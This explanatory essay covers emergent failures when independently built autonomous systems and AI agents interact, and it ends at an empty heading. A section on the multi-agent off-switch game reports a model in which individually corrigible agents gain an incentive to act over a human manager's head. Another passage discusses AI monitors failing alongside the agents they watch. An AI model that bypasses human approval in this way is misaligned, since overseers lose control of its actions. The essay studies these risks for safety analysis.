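# Emergent failures in combinations of autonomous systems, and why they cannot all be assessed in advance

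## What is a configuration, and who decides it?

Autonomous systems are machines and programs that act without a person steering each step, such as driverless cars, drones, factory robots, trading programs and, more recently, AI agents. Their makers mostly design and test them one at a time, but in use they interact, and a group of them can fail even though every member does what its maker intended. Safety engineers have long-established methods for predicting how a single machine can fail, but it is disputed whether those methods, or any others, can cover the combinations.

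At a crossroads without traffic lights, a family car from one maker, a delivery van from another and a driverless taxi from a third might arrive within a few seconds of each other, connect by radio and set the order in which they will cross. *Assuring Functional Safety in Open Systems of Systems* (Trapp, 2015) uses a crossroads assistant of this kind as an example. No vehicle could provide this function alone. While the vehicles are connected, their programs form one distributed algorithm, and the engineers who wrote each program did not know which other vehicles it would meet.

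Each vehicle here is a constituent system, meaning an independently built and run system that is useful by itself. The group is a system of systems, a whole made of constituent systems that keep their own owners, purposes and update schedules. *Looking back and forward* (Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo, 2024) quotes a 2019 international standard that also requires the whole to have a capability that no member has alone. The group is also an open system, because members can join, leave or change without a central decision.

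A configuration is the full description of such a group at a given moment: which constituent systems are present, their versions, states and roles, how they are connected, and the environment they are in. If the van's maker sends out a software update overnight, the same three vehicles at the same crossroads form a different configuration in the morning. Rain or a weak radio link also changes the configuration.

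Nobody decides the configuration at the crossroads. The makers choose the software versions, the owners choose when to travel, and the configuration results from these choices. In a factory, a single controller can decide it. *Computational Intelligence for Safety Assurance of Cooperative Systems of Systems* (Kabir and Papadopoulos, 2020) describes a production cell in which three robots drill a hole, insert a screw and tighten it. Each robot can do any of these jobs, one at a time. When the first robot's drill breaks, the controller swaps its job with the third robot's and reroutes the carts that carry the workpieces. The designers cannot tell beforehand which assignments the controller will make.

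The newest case is the AI agent, a program in which a language model plans, acts through tools and observes the results in a loop. Those tools can include other agents. An agent arranging a business trip might look up a hotel chain's booking agent and hand it part of the job, and the booking agent might then call a payment firm's agent that the traveller has never heard of. Cavalcante and colleagues describe constituent systems that designers know only in part and that the whole finds while running as "dynamically discovered". Their example is a fleet of drones, but the phrase fits agents even better, because agents don't have to travel to work together. A configuration of agents can form in a second and dissolve in a minute. It also changes if the company that supplies the language model replaces it, which may happen without the agent's owner doing anything.

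### What separates these wholes from one large machine

A transport system of connected cars and smart infrastructure differs from a single car in who has authority over its parts, since a car also contains many parts from different suppliers. Kabir and Papadopoulos point out that a carmaker can state the safety of a car as a set of requirements on its components, as laid down in the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262. The members of the transport system form what Kabir and Papadopoulos call a heterarchy, an arrangement in which nobody ranks above the rest, and there is no overall specification from which to derive what each member must provide to the others. Trapp describes the same gap during integration, when no root element has information about the whole system and could coordinate the process. There is also no human expert on the spot to approve the integration.

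Separate ownership affects how systems are updated. *System-of-Systems Complexity* (Kopetz, 2013) compares a single large machine with a system of systems. In the single machine, version control ensures that all changes fit together before a new version is released. In a system of systems, each owner changes its own system when it has a reason to, with little regard for the effect on the whole. Others can offer the owners incentives to act differently but cannot order them to. A system of systems that is correct today may therefore be incorrect tomorrow, even if the part being examined has not changed. Kopetz lists faults as exceptional in the single machine and normal in the system of systems. For how to develop each kind of system, the comparison lists a "process model" for the single machine and only three question marks for the system of systems.

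Independent systems can be mismatched at their boundaries. *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, a 2016 chapter by Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues, describes an American system that sends a temperature in Fahrenheit to a European one that reads it as Celsius. The same string of bits then has two meanings, although both programs are correct by their own specifications.

### Emergent behaviour

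Emergent behaviour is behaviour of the whole that arises from the interaction of its constituent systems and that none of them shows alone. Kopetz and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which a phenomenon is emergent only if explaining it requires concepts that do not belong in a description of the isolated parts. If the concepts that describe the parts are enough to explain the phenomenon, they call it "resultant".

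Their clearest example is deadlock in a seat-reservation program. Processes of type A lock the payment record and then the seat record, while processes of type B lock the same records in the opposite order. Any number of type A processes can run together without trouble, and so can any number of type B. When both types run together, sooner or later an A process holds the payment record while a B process holds the seat record. Each then waits for the other to release its record, and the program stops for good. No hardware has failed, and each process is doing what its programmer wrote. The description "waiting for ever" does not apply to one of these processes running alone.

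Emergence need not be harmful. Cavalcante and colleagues give the example of a flock of drones monitoring a flood. Each drone adjusts to its neighbours, so the flock forms, splits and rejoins without a leader, as its operators want. Kopetz and colleagues classify emergent behaviour by whether anyone expected it and whether it is useful. Expected, useful emergence is the reason for building a system of systems, and unexpected, useful emergence is a pleasant surprise. Designers can guard against harmful behaviour that they expect, but harmful behaviour that nobody expected can cause a catastrophic accident in a safety-critical system. Behaviour can move from one class to another. Deadlock, for example, baffled the people who first saw it, but computer scientists explained it fully around 1970, and students now learn the standard ways to prevent it.

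Researchers disagree about what "emergent" means. Cavalcante and colleagues hold that emergent behaviour is unexpected by definition, and they accept the awkward result that engineers must then design for expected unexpected behaviour. A 1999 paper by Ronald and co-authors, which Kopetz and colleagues discuss, also ties emergence to an observer's surprise. Kopetz and colleagues object that this makes emergence depend on the observer, so the same behaviour would be emergent for a novice but not for an expert. For the study of failures, their objection seems right. Deadlock was the same kind of event before and after 1970, but a definition based on surprise would drop each failure from the subject once somebody understood it.

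A third position still ties emergence to prediction, but does not depend on an observer. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) considers a system made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how the states of the parts change from one moment to the next. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from that rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step with no shortcut. This definition adds nothing mysterious to the parts.

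Bedau uses the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life as an illustration. It runs on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step, and a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three were. One pattern of five cells, the glider, returns to its original shape every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal, so anybody who has watched four steps can work out where an undisturbed glider will be after a million. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, spreads irregularly, throws off gliders and leaves debris, and is still growing after 150 steps. As far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow for ever was to let it run.

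Some philosophers, Wilson among them, object that "cannot be derived without simulation" describes the limits of our knowledge and not a feature of the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* tries to answer this objection. Bedau had already argued that even a calculator of unlimited power would have to go through the steps, only faster. On either view, an engineer who has no shortcut must run the simulation. The objection matters in practice only if a better theory might one day provide a shortcut, as it has for the glider.

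If meetings at a crossroads are more like the R pentomino, then an engineer with a perfect specification of every car still has to simulate each meeting step by step. That is laborious, but the engineer can do it before the cars meet. The greater difficulty is that a simulation needs the "external conditions" as input, and for an open system Bedau counts the parts that happen to flow in and out among those conditions. The simulation can therefore only cover the arrivals and departures that somebody thought to include.

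### Fault trees and failure mode and effects analysis

Failure analysis means working out in advance how a system can fail, why, and with what effects. The two techniques that Trapp names as the most widely used in practice work in opposite directions.

Fault tree analysis works backwards from one undesired "top event". Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s, and engineers in aviation, the chemical industry and other fields later adopted it (*JFTA-Bench*, 2026). The analyst identifies the top event's immediate causes, then the causes of those, and stops at basic events such as the failure of a single component. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough.

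Suppose the top event is that the van drives into the path of the taxi. This requires the van's camera to miss the taxi and the radio warning to fail, and the warning fails if either the taxi's transmitter or the van's receiver does. The two smallest combinations of failures that lead to the collision are therefore camera and transmitter, or camera and receiver. If each device fails on one trip in a hundred, independently of the others, the OR gate gives the warning a failure probability of 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199. The AND gate multiplies this by the camera's failure probability of 0.01, giving about one collision in 5,000 trips.

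In failure mode and effects analysis, analysts work forwards from the items in a system to the ways each can fail, and then to the effect of each failure on the whole. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of two amplifiers in parallel, each with a failure probability of 0.001. In 90% of failures, the amplifier goes "open" and the other keeps working. Another 5% are short circuits, which bring the system down, and the analysts cautiously assume that the remaining 5% do too. The probability that a single fault stops the system is therefore about 0.0002. That figure excludes the case in which both amplifiers go open, because analysts using this method consider one fault at a time. An extension covers pairs of faults, but NASA considers it feasible only where there are few redundant components.

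Both techniques start from a fixed list of parts. The first step in the 1980 US military standard *MIL-STD-1629A* is to define the system completely, including its internal functions and interfaces. NASA calls a fault tree a "snapshot" of a system at one time, for one configuration and one boundary. The tree for the van and the taxi would be wrong if an old car without a radio replaced the taxi. Safety standards rest on the same assumption. According to Trapp, they require engineers to consider every mode of operation of their own system and of all the systems it works with, which they can hardly do for systems they have never seen.

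Another difficulty is that analysts use both techniques to look for failures. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) notes that this makes it hard to include an autonomous system's normal performance in a fault tree, and in a deadlock every system is performing normally. NASA, however, distinguishes a failure from a fault, and gives the example of a drawbridge that opens exactly as commanded but at the wrong moment. The bridge has not failed, but the event still belongs in the tree. An analyst can therefore include working parts that act at a bad time, provided the analyst already knows which parts are present and which disaster to start from.

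### The claim

Kabir and Papadopoulos conclude from this gap that current techniques of failure analysis and safety assurance cannot fully certify a system before operation when it is unbounded and nobody can enumerate its configurations. These techniques all assume a bounded system, but a traffic system of connected autonomous cars and smart infrastructure, they write, "does not have a finite set of configurations". They propose that the systems carry safety models and check themselves during operation.

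The claim to be tested is that an open system of systems has infinitely many configurations and therefore cannot be fully certified before operation. Kabir and Papadopoulos assert that the number is infinite but give neither a count nor a proof. Their qualifier "using these techniques" limits the claim to the methods engineers had in 2020. Their abstract omits the qualifier and says only that the configurations "cannot be exhaustively analysed" in advance, which extends the claim to every method anyone could devise.

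## How can systems that each work correctly fail together?

Engineers need to assess combinations only if combinations can fail in ways that no check of the separate systems would reveal. Deadlock is one of several such failures. In all of them, a system "works correctly" if it does what its specification requires, and a specification covers only what its writers thought of.

### Properties and interactions that nobody checked

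In the 2012 talk *On Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby points out that a system can still fail after engineers have verified every component and every property they decided the whole must have, because it may also need a property that nobody wrote down. Verifying that property would have exposed the fault, but engineers often cannot state it in the vocabulary of the components. For example, a driverless car must avoid collisions, but the concept of a collision has no meaning in a specification of its brakes.

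Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, gives router synchronisation as an example. Routers, the devices that pass traffic through a computer network, send each other updates at regular intervals. If their timers gradually synchronise, the updates arrive in one burst and slow the network down, even though each router is still following its own schedule.

Engineers can also overlook an interaction. They verify that components A and B together deliver P, and that A and C together deliver Q. When all three run together, C disturbs A and B, and P fails. In a factory, A might be a radio network, B an emergency-stop button and C a camera. The engineers confirm that a stop signal crosses the network within a tenth of a second, and that the camera's pictures get through. At dusk the camera switches to larger pictures, as its maker intended, and the stop signal has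 to queue behind them. Rushby says the US aviation authority certifies only complete aircraft and engines because of such oversights. At the crossroads there is no complete system to certify, because the group forms only when the vehicles meet.

Rushby suspects that "emergence" is "more glitter than substance" and traces all such failures to ignorance of the requirements, of the components' behaviour or of their interactions. If so, each failure can be prevented once somebody understands it, as happened with deadlock. Ignorance of the requirements is the hardest to reduce, since no procedure lists the properties that nobody has thought of. Rushby's slides include two fatal accidents among their examples, the mid-air collision at Überlingen and the shooting down of US helicopters by US aircraft over Iraq, but do not analyse what went wrong.

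### Capabilities that are harmless apart

Some harms arise only when the outputs of several systems are combined. For example, a hospital's agent might publish admission dates without names, while an employer's agent tells callers which days a named employee was away. Anyone with both pieces of information can work out who was in hospital. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of leak among language models, in which each model stays within its access limits but their combined outputs reconstruct the protected information.

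Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, turns the pattern into a theorem. A compositional property is one that the whole is sure to have whenever each part has it, and Spera proves that safety is not such a property. The proof uses four definitions:

- A capability is something a system can do, such as reading a bill. Each capability is a node in a diagram.
- A rule leads from a set of input nodes to a set of output nodes. It fires only when all its inputs are present, and then its outputs become present too.
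- The closure of a set of capabilities is the set itself plus everything that the rules add to it, round after round, until no rule adds anything new.
- Some capabilities are forbidden. A set is safe if its closure contains none of them.

In Spera's introductory example, a travel program starts with two capabilities, understanding the customer's request and reading the customer's profile. Understanding the request unlocks searches for flights, hotels and visa rules. The profile, flight search and hotel search together unlock price comparison, and the price and visa results together unlock flight booking. After five rounds, the closure contains all twelve capabilities.

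The proof needs only three nodes (u₁, u₂ and the forbidden f) and one rule, which produces f from u₁ and u₂ together. An agent with u₁ alone cannot fire the rule, so its closure is {u₁}, which is safe. The closure of {u₂} is safe for the same reason. When the two agents join, their combined set {u₁, u₂} fires the rule and its closure contains f, so the union of two safe sets is unsafe.

Spera (2026), in *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure*, applies this to customer service at a telephone company. One capability is reading itemised bills, and another is reading payment methods and transactions. By one of the rules, the two together make it possible to export account data in bulk, which is forbidden. An agent with only one of these capabilities is safe, but a session with both is unsafe.

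The agents Spera describes have more capabilities than this, and the example fails for them. The billing, service and payment agents can all classify a customer's request and look up the customer's record. By the paper's own rules, these two capabilities lead to both the billing data and the payment data, so each of the three agents can reach the forbidden export alone. Spera's list of dangerous combinations omits this pair. The mistake occurred with twelve capabilities and six rules, and a real company would have many more of both.

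### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem is correct but modest, and Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. Researchers already knew the effect from logic programs, where a conclusion can need several premises, and from Petri nets, which are diagrams of processes that wait for several inputs. Security specialists have studied for decades how attackers combine harmless permissions into a dangerous one. Spera claims as new the application to AI agents and a method for computing what a group of them can safely acquire. A provisional patent covers the method, and Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, so there is a commercial interest in showing that companies need it.

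Another theorem in the paper, that a capability never adds more to a set than to any of its subsets, is false. In the three-node example, u₂ adds only itself to the empty set but adds both itself and f to {u₁}.

Rules with several inputs seem to be common. Spera found at least one in 42.6% of 900 recorded task runs from two public test sets for tool-using agents. This figure would include harmless cases, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, and Spera notes that it does not show that any safety incident took place.

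A group of safe agents is always safe if every rule has a single input, because a chain of such rules that ends in f must start from one capability, and the agent that holds it could have reached f alone. For rules with several inputs, Spera uses minimal unsafe sets, which are combinations of capabilities that stop being dangerous if any one is removed. A group is safe exactly when its combined capabilities contain no complete minimal unsafe set.

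The definitions also imply that every part of a safe set is safe. An authority could therefore draw up one list of capabilities whose closure contains nothing forbidden, and approve only agents that hold nothing outside the list. Every group of approved agents would then be safe. Because a strict enough test of the components does guarantee safety, Spera's statement that a design which validates components one by one has "no formal guarantee of system-level safety" is too strong. However, the restriction makes the agents less useful. At the telephone company, one such list leaves out payment data and customer lookup, and customer-service agents that cannot look up a customer would be of little use. Contracts between systems are a more flexible version of the same idea.

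The guarantee also depends on Spera's simplifying assumption that an extra capability can make more things possible and never prevents anything. But if the van at the crossroads relays warnings between two cars that cannot see each other, a safe group can become unsafe when the van leaves.

If all the rules are known, a program can quickly compute the closure of any group of agents, although Spera argues that listing every minimal unsafe set in advance is much harder. A particular combination can therefore still be assessed, but the theorem shows that ordinary approvals of the separate agents cannot replace that assessment. In an open system, the greater problem is knowing the rules, since a rule may join capabilities of two agents whose makers have never heard of each other.

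### Controllers that act on the same reading

Systems can also fail together by undoing each other's work. A feedback controller, such as a thermostat, measures how far something is from a target and acts to close the gap. According to *Design Obligations for Software, with Examples from Data Abstraction and Adaptive Systems* (2025), the controller's designer should show that the target is achievable, that the controller's actions lead to it, and that outside disturbances do not prevent the controller from reaching it.

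Suppose a climate unit checks a room once a minute and changes the temperature by 110% of the gap to 20 degrees. If the room is at 25 degrees, the unit lowers it by 5.5, to 19.5. A minute later the unit adds 0.55, which gives 20.05, and the gap continues to shrink to a tenth of its size every minute. Then somebody installs a second unit of the same design. If the room is at 25 degrees again, each unit lowers the temperature by 5.5, and the room falls to 14. Each then measures a gap of 6 degrees and adds 6.6, and the room heats up to 27.2. Each unit is now correcting an error that the two made together, and the swings grow by a fifth every minute.

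If n controllers each correct a fraction k of the gap at the same moment, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − nk, so the gap shrinks only if nk is between 0 and 2. With k = 0.6, one controller reduces the gap to 40%, two reduce it to 20% and three to 80%, but four increase it to 140%. An engineer who tested every pair and every group of three would find nothing wrong, and might conclude from the pairs that adding controllers helps.

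The units would work if they took turns and measured again before each correction, or if each made a smaller correction. These fixes require someone to set the order or know how many controllers there are, which is easy in a building with one owner and hard in an open system. Feedback loops need coordination even inside a single program. *A language for feedback loops in self-adaptive systems* (2018) describes a program in which one loop repairs faults and another improves performance, and their changes might conflict without coordination. Bisconti and colleagues expect small deviations to grow in a similar way when language models use each other's output as input, but their argument is conceptual and they report no measurements of their own.

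### Agents that each accept correction

An agent's best choice can also change when other agents are present. An agent is corrigible if it lets humans oversee it and switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) study whether a group of corrigible agents is itself corrigible.

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017) models one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision or switch itself off. Acting has a value u, which the human knows and the agent can only estimate, and being off has the value 0. If the human never errs, an agent that is unsure whether u is positive does best to wait, because the human will stop the action if u is negative.

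In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the human can make mistakes and approves the action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's estimate of u is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the agent prefers to wait, or is indifferent, exactly when μ lies between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. If σ and β are both 1, this range is −0.5 to 0.5. Outside this range, the agent expects to lose more from the human's mistakes than it gains from the human's knowledge.

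In the group version, two agents under one human choose at the same moment whether to act, wait or switch off, and they cannot communicate. Everyone receives the same actual payoff, but the agents estimate it differently, and each knows the other's estimates. An agent is individually corrigible if, when the other agent is off, waiting is at least as good for it as acting or switching off. The group is corrigible if it is a Nash equilibrium for both agents to wait, meaning neither can gain by changing its choice alone, and if no equilibrium exists in which an agent would rather not wait.

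Their example is a firm with two advertising campaigns. Each agent can launch its campaign over the manager's head, ask the manager, or scrap the campaign. If both campaigns run, they share the budget 40 to 60, and the joint payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each agent expects 0.48 from its own campaign and −0.48 from the other's, and σ and β are 1. The expected payoffs are as follows, with agent 1's estimate first:

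| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

When the other campaign is off, each agent prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48). If both wait, however, agent 1 can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching (0.10) than by waiting (0.03), and after that agent 1 has no reason to switch back. Both launching is the only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random, although each agent expects less from it than from both waiting. Waiting is risky because the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money.

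The margins in this example are thin, and 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5, but the effect also occurs with less extreme estimates. If the estimates are m and −m, the paper's formulas make it an equilibrium for both to launch for every m above 0.3. Agrawal and colleagues also report the effect for several other ways of combining the payoffs.

Corrigibility does carry over to the group if the payoffs add up, so that running both campaigns is worth u₁ + u₂. The other agent's campaign then contributes the same amount whether the first agent launches, waits or scraps its own, so it doesn't affect the first agent's choice. This holds for any number of agents. A fixed bonus of 0.15 for running both campaigns is enough to make corrigibility fail. An agent that expects 0.4 from its own campaign then expects to add 0.55 if the other campaign is running, which is over the limit.

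An earlier version of the paper uses a different example, in which two countries' AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Agrawal and colleagues assign each country a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for humans and 3 if both act immediately. Both outcomes are equilibria, so if one system acts immediately, the other country does better if its system does too. Here the bad outcome is possible but not inevitable, and a credible promise to wait might prevent it.

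These results concern ideal agents that calculate expected payoff, and they come with no experiments on real agents. They also assume that an agent can override the off switch. If the advertising agents had no technical way to launch without the manager, their incentive to do so would not matter.

### Copies that fail alike

All the failures described so far depend on a link between the systems. In *SoK*, a survey of security in groups of AI agents, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend removing the link to see whether the failure persists, shrinks or disappears. If it persists unchanged, the interaction did not cause it.

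Systems with no link between them can still fail in the same way at the same time because they share a design, a model or a trigger. This is called correlated failure. Suppose each of 100 delivery robots fails on one day in a hundred. If they fail independently, the chance that all 100 fail on the same day is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. If they are copies of one model, and low winter sun makes that model fail on one day in a hundred, then all 100 robots work on 99 days and all fail on the remaining day. Both fleets average one failure a day, and testing a single robot, however extensively, cannot distinguish them.

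The difference matters most where engineers rely on one system to cover for another. The fault tree for the van and the taxi multiplied the camera's failure probability by that of the radio warning, which is valid only if the two fail independently. Computer scientists once hoped to make software failures independent by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) recounts a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which such versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous specifications the same way and choosing similar designs. Voting can still improve reliability, but by less than one would expect from multiplying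 the failure probabilities.

Copies of one AI model have far more in common than programmers with similar training. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when AI models of the same kind write, defend and test software, they tend to fail in the same places at all three stages. Bisconti and colleagues raise the same concern about AI supervisors that resemble the agents they monitor.

It can be hard to tell how many shared failures come from similarities between the systems. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that whether models seem to agree too much depends on the baseline chosen for how often independent models would agree. Two unrelated models may make the same errors because some questions are hard for every model. Whatever the cause, a backup doesn't help when it fails under the same conditions as the main system. For example, two cameras that both fail in fog cannot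 cover for each other, even if different companies built them.

Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes two ways many AI agents could go wrong at about the same time. Bad behaviour could spread from agent to agent, or something in a shared environment, such as a popular website, could trigger it in all of them. Cutting the links between the agents would stop the spread, but agents that read the same website could still fail together.

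Anderson recommends monitoring agents with AI models different from the agents' own, ideally from a different family. This variety makes it less likely that everything fails at once. But it also increases the number of different systems that can interact, and so the number of combinations to assess.

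## What changes when the systems learn?

Test results for a combination of systems stay valid only while the systems keep responding in the same way, and learning changes how they respond. Suppose the van at the crossroads brakes early whenever another vehicle comes close. After a week of crossings, the taxi's program has learned that the van always gives way, and it starts to pull out sooner. The van's program learns from these close encounters to wait even longer, which leads the taxi's program to pull out sooner still. An engineer who tested the two vehicles on a Monday would find them crossing differently a week later.

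An environment is non-stationary if the link between an action and its result changes over time. A system learning alone in a fixed environment can practise until it finds a behaviour that works well. When several systems learn together, each is part of the others' environment, so when one changes its behaviour, it changes what the others have to learn.

### Retraining, memory and reading

An AI agent can learn in three ways. Retraining changes the numbers inside its language model, when the model's supplier chooses. An agent with a stored memory keeps notes on past tasks and consults them in later ones, so its behaviour can change even though the model stays the same. An agent also responds to what it reads during a task, including messages from other agents. This can redirect it within minutes, but the effect ends with the task unless the agent saves a note.

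A rule that requires new tests after every software update would cover retraining but not new notes in an agent's memory. Each note puts the agent in a new state and so, strictly speaking, creates a new configuration, but no owner could repeat the tests after every note.

### Two players who learn from payoffs

Game theory provides the simplest setting for studying learners that affect each other. *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games* (Galla and Farmer, 2011) uses a learning rule that economists have found reasonably approximates how people learn in games. Each player keeps a score for every possible move. After each round, the player reduces the old scores by a fraction α and adds to each what that move would have earned, on average, against the other player's current mix of moves. The player then picks a move with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score.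 With α = 0 a player never forgets, and with α = 1 only the last round counts. With β = 0 all moves are equally likely, while a large β strongly favours the move with the best score.

Suppose a patrol drone and a smuggler's drone each choose one of two gates. The patrol gains 1 if they choose the same gate and loses 1 if they don't, and the smuggler's payoffs are the reverse. If both choose each gate half the time, neither can do better by changing. If chance then pushes the scores slightly out of balance, the learning rule multiplies this small imbalance by √((1 − α)² + β²) each round. If α and β are both 0.1, this factor is about 0.91, and play settles back to half and half. If α is 0.01 and β is 0.2, the factor is 1.01, so the imbalance grows by 1% a round. The smuggler moves to the neglected gate, the patrol follows, the smuggler moves back, and they end up cycling, each strongly favouring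 first one gate and then the other.

Play can also become chaotic, which means that it never repeats, even though the learning rule involves no chance, and that tiny differences at the start grow until two courses of play no longer resemble each other. Sato, Akiyama and Farmer demonstrated this in 2002 for players learning a generalised version of rock-paper-scissors. In their abstract, quoted in *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), they call it the first demonstration of chaos in learning a basic two-person game. When one player's gain was always the other's loss, the course of learning could be simple or complex, depending on where the players started.

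To find out whether such behaviour is typical, Galla and Farmer gave two players 50 possible moves each and drew the payoffs at random. They varied α and the correlation Γ between the two players' payoffs. At Γ = −1 one player wins exactly what the other loses, and at Γ = 0 the payoffs are unrelated. Play tended to settle when Γ was near −1 and the players forgot quickly. When Γ was near 0 and memories were long, play usually cycled or became chaotic. In the most irregular example, a move could be very likely for a short time and then fall to a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². A tester who watched only while the probability was low would have no reason to suspect that the move was ever used.

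The type of irregularity affects how much a tester can learn from records. If play cycles, or is chaotic in only a few dimensions, the tester can search the records for a similar moment and see what followed. Galla and Farmer often found high-dimensional chaos, in which two moments are hardly ever similar enough for this, and they argue that no reasonable amount of data would help. They conjecture that some games would produce such chaos under any learning method, but they tested only one kind of learning.

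### More players

*The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) extended the model from two players to any number p. If there are very many moves and learning is slow, only Γ and the ratio α/β matter. For unrelated payoffs, play settles on a single outcome only if α/β is greater than √(e(p − 1)), where e is about 2.718. This threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16.4 for a hundred. With β at 0.01, each player must therefore forget more than 1.6% of their scores each round for play to settle between two players, and more than 16.4% for it to settle among a hundred.

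The unstable region also grows without limit as players join competitive games, where Γ lies between −1 and 0. On a chart of α/β against Γ, its area is roughly √(e(p − 1)), where p is the number of players. In this model, two players whose gains and losses cancel out always settle if they forget at all, but three or more become chaotic when their memories are long enough.

Sanders and colleagues checked the theory with simulations of two to five players, and the unstable region grew as predicted. But the theory assumes very many moves, and in the five-player games each player had only four. In some of those games, play settled where the theory predicted it would not. Larger games were infeasible to simulate, because a game with ten players and ten moves each has 100 billion payoffs.

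These results describe typical random games, but real systems are not random. Traffic rules exist to make driving easy to learn. A car also has to deal only with the vehicles near it, whereas each payoff in the model depends on what every player does. Trading programs are closer to the model, and Galla and Farmer name financial markets as a likely place for high-dimensional chaos.

Drivers also share an interest in not colliding. Sanders and colleagues found that when payoffs are positively correlated, players with long memories do settle, but on one of several possible outcomes. With more players, this happens under a wider range of conditions. A tester who runs the group once therefore sees only one of the stable outcomes it could have reached.

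### Conventions among language models

Experiments with language models show how a group settles on one of several possible outcomes. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) formed groups of 24 agents from copies of one model. At each step, two agents chosen at random each named a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. Nobody retrained the models, so the agents could learn only from this record.

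Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic. The whole group was using one letter by round 15 with every model except the oldest, Llama 2. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from 26 letters.

If the agents had no preferences, each letter should have won equally often, but some won far more often than others. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M. A Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. After two meetings, it was no longer neutral. An agent that had failed with M and then Q chose M next in 84.8% of cases, but an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q in only 45.1%. Averaged over the eight most likely histories, the chance of choosing M was 56.3%. Agents therefore met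 M more often, which strengthened the preference until the whole group used M. A tester who questions a new agent will not find this bias, because it lies in how the agent responds to past meetings.

An established convention could also be overturned. Flint Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, and the share needed to convert the group ranged from 2% for Llama 3 to 67% for Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents that began by agreeing on Q switched to M without such agents or any other intervention, and with no change in their members or model.

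Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) asked several models about the prompt, and all of them described it as a two-player game. If each agent had kept the first letter that worked with a partner, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would not have agreed. A memorised result would also not explain why Llama 3.1 groups abandon an established convention. The reply is convincing on these points, although it doesn't rule out that training data influenced which letters won. Tests of single new agents miss the bias whatever its source, and that matters more to a tester than where the bias came from.

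### When learning makes a group predictable

Learning can also remove uncertainty, so that a large group can be easier to predict than a small one. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with pairs of words and many group sizes. In small groups, early luck could decide which word won. As groups grew, one word won more and more often, and above a certain size it won every time. That size was as low as two agents for one combination of model and words, and about 10,000 for another.

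However, predictions based on too few agents can be wrong. For one pair of words, a single Llama agent preferred one word, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other. Extrapolating from one agent, or from a group of five, would have predicted the wrong word. For two other pairs, large Llama groups never settled on either word.

Flint and colleagues could study very large groups because they first measured how a model responds to each possible memory, then simulated the game with those responses. This works well for two words and a short memory. With a memory of five meetings, as in the earlier experiment, two words give 4⁵ = 1,024 possible full memories, while ten words give 100⁵, or 10 billion. An agent that keeps notes in ordinary language has far more possible memories.

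Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, also predicted a group's behavior from measurements of single agents. They simulated networks of 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of its contacts had shared it. When 2 of an agent's 10 contacts had shared the post, the agent almost never did. When 20 of 100 had, which is the same proportion, the probability that the agent shared it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were wrong. When Baumann and Starnini measured the response for each number of contacts, they could predict how far a post would spread, including the point at which it suddenly reached most of the network.

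This is good evidence that emergent behaviour can be predicted from the parts. But these agents had no memory of earlier decisions, so their responses did not change after they were measured. If agents learn, the measurements go out of date, unless the tester has also measured how every possible experience would change the agents.

### Selection without learning

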